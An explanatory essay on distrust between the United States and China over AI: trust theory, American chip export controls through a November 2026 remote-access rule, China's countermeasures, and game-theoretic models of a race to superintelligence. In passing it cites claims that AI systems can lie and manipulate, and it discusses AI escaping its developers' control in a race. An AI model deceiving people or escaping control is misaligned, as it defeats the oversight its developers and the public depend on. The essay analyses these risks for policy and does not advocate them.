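# Distrust between the major AI powers and the dispute over universal AI governance

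## Trust, shared governance and technology restrictions

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government fears what the other might do with a decisive advantage. Peaceful and military AI are hard to separate, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner both to repair a hospital network and to break into a foreign one. Some dangers would hurt both countries regardless of which was ahead, such as a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen or a system escaping its developers' control. States have responded to shared dangers before with treaties, inspections and common technical standards, but doing so for AI is difficult because neither Washington nor Beijing readily believes the other's promises.

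Some argue that the United States and China must build mutual trust before anyone builds highly capable AI, and that the rules must bind every AI power. In their view, American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips destroy the trust this requires. Some critics reply that the restrictions are necessary because China has given no grounds for trust. Others think rivals can strike narrow agreements without much trust. The disagreement is partly about words, since people use "trust" to mean several different things, and partly about export law, which has changed every year since 2022.

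### What trust between states means

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a "belief that the other side is trustworthy, that is, willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). Mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit one's cooperation than return it.

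Trust is a belief about what a rival prefers. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size until both had tests for its dangers. Chinese officials who trust Washington think it would rather have both countries hold back than race ahead alone. Officials who distrust it expect it to take the lead as soon as China stops. The belief can be right or wrong, and it comes in degrees. The worse the result of being cheated, the surer a state must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back. The trust threshold is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back is still the better choice. Two states have a trust deficit when trust is too low for an agreement from which both would gain.

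A government may feel no goodwill toward a rival, dislike its political system and compete with it in every market, yet still judge that it would rather keep a particular agreement than break it. Conversely, friendly summits can leave each delegation convinced that the other will cheat.

Reliance on the other side's self-interest is harder to separate from trust, because a state may prefer to keep an agreement for purely selfish reasons. Kydd's definition of trust excludes restraint based on fear of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, and only the threat of retaliation prevents cheating. Kydd argued that trust plays no part in such a world, since everybody already knows that the other would cheat if it could get away with it. Trust matters when a state does not know which kind of rival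 it faces. An essay in E-International Relations contrasts this view with that of the Israeli politician Ehud Barak, who rejected trust as a basis for negotiation. Barak argued that every leader defends the interests of his own state, so negotiators should look for a deal that serves both sides' interests. The essay agrees with Kydd that some trust is necessary even then.

Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement, through inspection, monitoring or technical means. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns what a rival is doing, but not what it intends. If the inspector would catch cheating early enough for a state to respond, that state can accept the risk of signing with a rival it trusts only a little.

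Scholars disagree about where trust comes from, which affects whether it can come before shared governance. On the usual rationalist account, states trust each other based on information about each other's interests, and they create international institutions to solve problems of distrust. *Before Hegemony* (Rathbun, 2011) calls this strategic trust and argues that the account is incomplete, because generalized trust, a belief about whether others in general are trustworthy, comes before institutions and makes them easier to build. If Rathbun is right, a treaty body cannot be relied on to create all the trust it needs. That gives some support to people who want trust first, but he was writing about security organisations among states, and he treated generalized trust as an ideological disposition, which two governments can hardly create on a schedule.

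Trust can also be too low by mistake. The article *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives. Leaders may make this worse by promoting distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their own rule or policy. Kydd, however, concluded that American suspicion of the Soviet Union in the early Cold War had a real basis, and that the conflict was not fundamentally a tragic misunderstanding between two states that only wanted to be safe. A trust deficit may therefore be an error or an accurate judgement, and the level of suspicion alone is not enough to tell which.

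### The security dilemma

In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how two states can become enemies without either wanting it. He observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond with steps of their own, and all of them end up more heavily armed but no more secure. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

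AI that finds vulnerabilities in software fits his description closely. An American laboratory might train a model to search the software that runs the country's power grid, so that engineers can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Officials in Beijing would see a model that could search the Chinese grid just as well. They could not tell from outside which use its owners intend, so they would speed up their own work, and American officials would take that as proof of hostile intent. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), an opinion article by a Georgetown University lecturer, describes nearly the same fears. American officials suspected that Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, and China's leaders feared that the United States could use the same models against Chinese networks.

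A security dilemma exists only if both states mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate, the other's alarm is justified, and its gestures of reassurance invite exploitation. Each government can find evidence that the other wants to dominate. MacCarthy quotes an American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which a Chinese planner would not see as self-defence. The US Commerce Department has cited China's military modernisation to justify its chip controls since they began.

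### Universal and club governance

Universal governance here means rules and institutions for AI that are open to all states and binding on all the major AI powers. A declaration that any country may sign but that Washington or Beijing ignores is not universal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, is close to the universal model. Club governance means rules that allied or like-minded states agree among themselves, with rivals left out. A clear example is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated what technology they would withhold from the Soviet bloc. A club is easier to set up because its members already trust one another enough. But it puts no obligation on the rival whose conduct worries the members most, and the rival may see it as an alliance against itself.

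### American restrictions from October 2022 to the summer of 2026

Export controls require a government licence before a technology is sent or made available abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the controls that matter for AI. These controls focus on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, because the most capable chips come from few companies and are easier to count than ideas or software.

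The first set of controls dates from October 2022. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers, and items for manufacturing advanced semiconductors. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened it, with the stated purpose of further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies for its military. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the "direct product" doctrine named in the title, American law can apply to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology.

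In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the worldwide supply of advanced chips and AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the model weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without individual authorisation. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive destinations could expect refusal. Washington wrote the rule alone, so it was not a governance agreement, but it resembled a club in that it favoured close allies and excluded rivals.

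The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration told officials that month not to enforce the rule pending its revocation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The formal rescission came eighteen months later, in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it also removed the control on model weights. The older restrictions on chips for China stayed in force throughout.

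In January 2026 the administration loosened one of these restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 go through this review. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H200 uses the same logic die as Nvidia's H100 but has more and better memory. The institute also wrote that both chips exceeded the performance thresholds in force at the time by almost ten times.

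The conditions in the Federal Register are strict. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume its maker ships to customers for use in the United States. Exports may not take foundry capacity away from American orders, and the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The change in review policy shows what Washington is prepared to consider, but it doesn't show how many chips have been shipped to China.

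By June 2026 restrictions had extended to the models themselves, and foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Mythos and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. A month later MacCarthy wrote of the "surprise revelation of an effective kill switch" in export control directives, probably referring to this episode, and described a de facto licensing regime in which American officials decide which models the public may use. He concluded that other countries will be slow to give up Chinese models if American ones can be withdrawn overnight for reasons that Washington does not disclose. Access to a hosted model can be cut off within hours, for allies as well as rivals, whereas a chip that has already been exported keeps working whatever Washington later decides.

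### The rule of November 2026

The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it left unclear whether this covered remote access, which means renting computing power in a foreign data centre instead of importing the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

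On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to close the loophole (its press release is dated the 15th). The rule took effect when it was published three days later. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that President Trump left on the day of the release for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The rule uses "super intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires the change. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual statement as a sign that the agencies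 disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reasoning for treating the rental of large amounts of computing power like a shipment of the hardware. Renters can use that power to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Suppose a data centre in Norway orders Nvidia chips and plans to rent some of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai. Under the main American export control, the supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. It needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the site will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance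 (TPP) is the American government's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the total for all the chips involved. A Norwegian subsidiary of the Shanghai company would count as Chinese because of its parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed destinations, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Splitting an order between buildings that work together does not avoid the control, because the bureau adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities in a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The control also reaches beyond the direct customer. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that if a Norwegian start-up rents the chips and uses them to train a model for the Shanghai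 company, that also counts as provision "for" a Chinese company. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips will be used in a way the control covers, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

The obligation still applies after the hardware is delivered. If the Norwegian operator has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive but signs one a year later, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator must apply for a licence even if it bought the machines second-hand. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold on 19 November had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

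One exception depends on the type of use. Computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, needs no licence if the bureau receives a report of the arrangement. Software that generates text, images or code does not qualify. Even this exception is muddled, because Katten points out that the explanatory preamble gives operators of recommender systems 90 days and then says they need a licence.

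The bureau has promised to judge licence applications for rentals case by case, which is formally more lenient than the presumption of refusal it still applies to most direct sales of advanced chips to China. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that officials are open to granting licences, but notes that they have not published the factors they will weigh. Until the bureau issues its first decisions, it will be unclear whether the requirement amounts to a near-total ban or a routine approval process.

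A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, on the ground that these destinations carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. This raises the number of countries subject to such a requirement from about 40 to about 45. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times reports that Singapore and Malaysia have opened inquiries into onward shipments. The bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

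Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the new licence, but the data-centre control still applies to it. WilmerHale stresses that it needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies there.

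Lawyers doubt that all of the restrictions will hold up. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to regulate such services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The bureau now maintains that its existing rules already required a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user, taking more than half of a data centre's compute. The National Law Review mocks this as a prohibition that nobody had noticed since 2023, and Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. In May 2025 the bureau had described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a "red flag", which is much weaker than a violation.

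### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The threshold sounds enormous and is fairly small. TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's specification for the H100, in its usual server version, comes to about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros. That gives

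989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

The H200 has the same logic die and therefore the same rating. Dividing the threshold by the rating gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

With 757 H100s the total is 11,984,824, just under the limit, and one more chip would exceed it. Since these chips usually come eight to a server, the limit in practice is 94 servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch, which made the same calculation with a rounder rating. A newer chip with twice the rating would halve the number.

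Some cases show where the line falls. All of them assume H100s in a country outside the five, for customers with headquarters in China.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Licence for the data-centre control? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 chips at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 chips at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two sites with no link | 6,332,800 at each | No |
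| 1,000 chips at a site that an American company runs | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 chips used only to rank products in a shop | 15,832,000 | No, with a report to the bureau |

The fourth row leaves less room for cheating on training than it seems to. Chips that train a single large model together have to exchange data constantly, and sites that do that are linked. A Chinese company could, however, spread its everyday services over many small, separate sites, because the chips running those services don't need to exchange data.

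It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined, and the answer could change the table a good deal. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total for all Chinese customers. Katten refers to more than 12 million aggregate TPP going to "a" company, and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 chips each would need no licence on Katten's wording, but would be well over the limit if the bureau adds them together.

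WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The comparison is rough, since the older figure limited a year's deliveries to one buyer and the new one limits the capacity available to Chinese customers. A customer just under the new threshold could use 757 H100s. If these chips trained a model in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a common working assumption, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take nearly thirteen months to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The rule therefore leaves enough capacity to train smaller models and run services, but makes it slow to train a very large model at any one unlicensed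 site.

### China's own restrictions

Beijing's strongest means of pressure is its control over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for permanent magnets, electric motors and many other products. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it announced much broader restrictions that closely followed the American model. China's Ministry of Commerce claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Washington does over foreign chips made with American technology. The ministry also said it would review exports case by case if they were destined for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

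China's October measures soon became part of a trade. On 29 September the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign firms in which they own at least half. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2025), China suspended the October restrictions and the United States delayed its own rule after Trump and Xi negotiated in South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. Neither government repealed anything, and the April licensing requirement was not part of the exchange. Although the two governments had very little trust in each other, each could see the other's concession and reverse its own.

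China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, including chips that Washington permits. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had downgraded that chip specifically to comply with American export rules. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The terms of such unpublished guidance are harder to establish than those of American regulations, which come with a docket number, an effective date and a period for public comment. The guidance is also harder to bargain over, because foreign negotiators have no published text to ask Beijing to withdraw.

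China and the United States are also restricting each other's AI models. MacCarthy reports that China has approved no American models for domestic use, though its authorities long tolerated researchers who reached them through foreign proxies. By July 2026 the authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. He also says China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, after years in which Chinese companies had usually let anyone download the weights. MacCarthy was arguing for cooperation and had an interest in making this trend look alarming, but he lists similar American measures. The Defense Department already bans Chinese models from its systems, and the State Department has instructed embassies to warn other countries about them.

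## The case that trust must come before highly capable AI

Washington and Beijing each justify their restrictions by what the other might do, and the people who run AI companies justify their speed in much the same way. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari built an argument on this reasoning in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing on 24 March 2025. He asks AI leaders why they move so fast when the risks are so large. Almost all of them answer that they would rather be careful, but that if they slow down and their competitors do not, the most ruthless people will dominate the world. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent systems they are building, the same people say they could.

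Harari calls this a paradox. People have thousands of years of experience with other people. They know something about the human craving for power and what keeps it in check, and they have learned to extend trust from bands of a few dozen to nations of more than a billion. But they have almost no experience with AI, and even primitive systems can already lie and manipulate. He concludes that people should build more trust among themselves before they develop superintelligent agents. Eight days earlier, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, he told an audience in Japan that distrust between humans was the biggest crisis in the world because it makes the AI revolution so dangerous.

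Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Developers and governments race because they do not trust their rivals to hold back.
2. Racing takes time and money away from making AI systems safe.
3. A highly capable system that its makers built in a hurry deserves less trust than the human rival they feared.
4. Therefore people should build trust between the rivals before anyone builds such a system.

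The argument also assumes that developers would slow down if they trusted their rivals, and that trust can grow faster than the technology. Harari's evidence for the first assumption is what executives told him, but executives have an interest in saying "we would love to slow down, but the others won't let us." Some of them may be racing for money or glory, and trusting their competitors would not remove those motives.

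### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a tougher version of the argument that does not rely on goodwill. It responds to proposals for the United States to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, in a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended something close to this in November 2024.

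The case for such a programme rests on two assumptions. One is that the first state to have ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are well informed and rational, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions from advocates of racing, without defending them, and argue that anyone who holds them should fear a race, for three reasons.

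The first danger is war. If ASI would leave China defenceless, a Chinese government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not have noticed what ASI means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time to work on safety. Chinese spying would erase the American lead if it succeeded, and preventing it would give China more reason to use force.

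A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its owners just as much if they lost control of it. To give them a decisive advantage, its abilities would have to improve faster than any rival could match, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it.

The last danger is that winning the race would make a coup at home much easier. A handful of people would command the winning system, which would give them an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Americans who want to win in order to protect liberal democracy might see it overthrown by whoever ran the project.

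This argument is strong against people who expect ASI to give one state a decisive military advantage, but weak against everyone else. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved armies gradually, other states could keep up and no one would gain a decisive lead. They also accept that the United States could seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to ASI. An official who supports chip controls for that more modest purpose can agree with nearly everything they wrote.

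### Whether China is racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) keeps war and loss of control on the list of dangers, but replaces domestic tyranny with the risk that the United States might lose the race. At most one country can win, and there is no guarantee that it will be the United States.

Rendall and colleagues describe a less mechanical path to war than Katzke and Futerman do. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let software take part in launch decisions. Because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, two governments could each enter a crisis believing they would win. If either feared that AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might be quick to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would readily attack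 another over what looks like harmless research, and they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI. But they do not rule out an attack, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

They also argue that racing cuts safety work because a powerful system is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A developer who puts enormous value on being first will therefore be tempted to skip that work. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety and for the public to discuss the risks.

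Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in the race. They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach ASI first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying and gain from it. Even Washington has been inconsistent, since it loosened its controls to allow sales of the H200 chip to China.

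This evidence deserves some weight, but less than they put on it. Public statements reveal little about a secret programme. A country short of advanced chips may look restrained when it is merely slow, and its behaviour could change once it has them. There is also some contrary evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in late 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. And the American inconsistency became less apparent in November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

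If Rendall and colleagues are right, though, American distrust rests partly on a mistake, and correcting it would be much easier than winning over a hostile government. They warn that the chance to do so may not last, because China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was. A restrained China could give the United States a reason to hold back or equally a reason to race ahead, depending on the kind of game the two countries are playing.

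### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a group of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter gains more from the stag than from a rabbit, so nobody wants to leave the hunt as long as the others stay. But a hunter who expects the others to leave should go for a rabbit, since waiting for the stag alone will leave him hungry. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone cooperates or no one does, and which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the others to do.

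In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt. The stag, the prize that requires cooperation, is partly the gains from commercial AI and partly the prevention of disastrous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one government overestimates the threat from the other. They contrast this with chicken, in which two drivers head toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses, so a player who expects the other to swerve should keep driving. They think AI is different because one country's use of a model does not use it up. For example, anyone can run an openly released Chinese model without taking it away from anyone else.

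That is true of models, but it doesn't settle the matter. Although two countries can use the same translation software, they can't both have military superiority over each other. Babic and Wong also respond to a weak argument for racing. They don't discuss the usual one, that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

A stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma in a single payoff. The illustrative payoffs below show how good each outcome is for one state, where higher numbers are better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

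| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains, it is better to restrain (4 against 3). If the rival races, it is better to race (2 against 0). This is a stag hunt, so the right choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Then

expected value of restraint = 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

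expected value of racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so the trust threshold for this table is *p* = 2/3. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to do the same, but at 60 per cent it should race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to the loser for a generation. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*, or *p* > 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of trust can produce restraint, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint.

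The threshold climbs steeply as the prize grows. With the other three payoffs unchanged:

| Value of racing against a restrained rival | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 3.9 | 95% |
| 5 | None is high enough |

The implications of the claim that China is not racing depend on whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence of Chinese restraint gives the United States a reason to restrain itself in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only shows how easily the United States could win.

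Even in a stag hunt, one side's trust is not enough. If both governments have the payoffs in the first table, but Washington thinks Beijing is 80 per cent likely to hold back while Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at only 50 per cent, then Washington holds back, Beijing races, and Washington gets the worst outcome. Washington was right about what Beijing wanted but overlooked Beijing's doubts about American restraint.

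### What winning is worth

Katzke and Futerman classify the race to ASI as a trust dilemma. They reason that the risks of war, loss of control and domestic tyranny make a race so dangerous that each state would prefer not to develop ASI if it believed the other would not. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the cooperator, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other side did. Their text makes sense only if the defector gets the 2. In that case, if *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates, restraint is better when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

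Another example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of ASI if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance of seeing China build ASI if it holds back. Suppose too that it considers the two outcomes equally bad. It should then build, since 10 per cent is less than 20. On these figures, holding back makes sense only if the chance of a Chinese project is below 10 per cent, which means a trust threshold of 90 per cent. Katzke and Futerman reply that Washington must also count the dangers of war and of tyranny at home. If those dangers brought the total risk of going ahead to 30 per cent, holding back would be the better choice. The reply is fair, but the threshold ranges from 11 to 90 per cent within one paper, and none of the inputs was measured.

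*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) acknowledges how much depends on these choices. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) It argues that cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks of advanced AI, raises the value of mutual restraint in its table from 3 to 5 on that basis, and finds that the game becomes a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon published by the American research organisation RAND, has a different starting point, as its title indicates. In its newsletter, RAND adds that cooperation could become possible if Washington and Beijing judged that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also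 starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Take the version in which racing alone is worth 5, and suppose both governments come to believe that any race, by one side or both, carries a risk of losing control that lowers each side's payoff by 1.5 points. Racing alone is now worth 3.5, mutual racing 0.5, and lone restraint −1.5. Each side then does better by holding back only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will too. If a mutual race is more dangerous than a lone one, and lowers each payoff by 4 points instead of 1.5, then mutual racing is worth −2, which is worse than the −1.5 from holding back alone. Each side should then hold back whatever the other does, so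 trust again makes no difference.

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, found a similar pattern in a more careful model. Two states choose between racing to ASI and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which hurts everyone. The model measures the cost of losing control, *C*, against a safe victory, which counts as 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). For two equally capable states with little doubt about what it takes to build ASI, pausing is the best reply to a pause when

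*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.5 − 1

In this model, if the winner takes everything, both states race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and no amount of trust will stop them. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. Between these limits, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the limits drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a much smaller fear of losing control is enough to make a pause possible.

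When one state is well ahead, the model has a fourth possibility, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader is frightened enough to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. Better relations would not help, because the laggard prefers to race. The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it treats a contest that would last years as a single decision. It also assumes that losing control would be equally bad for both governments, and that both know how bad. In practice they may disagree about this, and a worried government would be unwise to assume that its rival is worried too.

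Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach much the same result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms adjust their speed of development continuously instead of deciding once. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms can only race, and if it is high, racing is no longer stable. In between, they may either race or pace themselves. The firms in the model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before the other notices.

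Harari's argument therefore applies only when the danger is large enough, compared with the prize, that each side would hold back if it trusted the other, but small enough that neither would hold back alone. Someone who thinks that the winner will rule the world and that the control problem is easy would have to change their mind about the technology before Harari's advice was of any use to them. Roussel and colleagues think opinion is moving in the right direction, and cite warnings from leading scientists, polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that people are worried about AI, but not how much military advantage a government would give up because of it.

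### Trusting a rival and trusting a machine

Harari's paradox may depend on two meanings of the word "trust". When an executive says that he cannot trust a competitor, he means that the competitor would take advantage of him if he slowed down. When he says that he trusts his own system, he means that his engineers know how to make it do what they want. These attitudes are compatible, just as a pilot can distrust a rival airline's promises and still board an aircraft that his own mechanics have tested. Long experience with human beings can also give a government reason to distrust its rival, because thousands of years of history include many broken treaties.

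Harari accepts that developers can try to design AI to be safe, but he replies that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so it may depart from what its designers intended. As it stands, this argument from definition does not show that AI will change for the worse, or how often that would happen.

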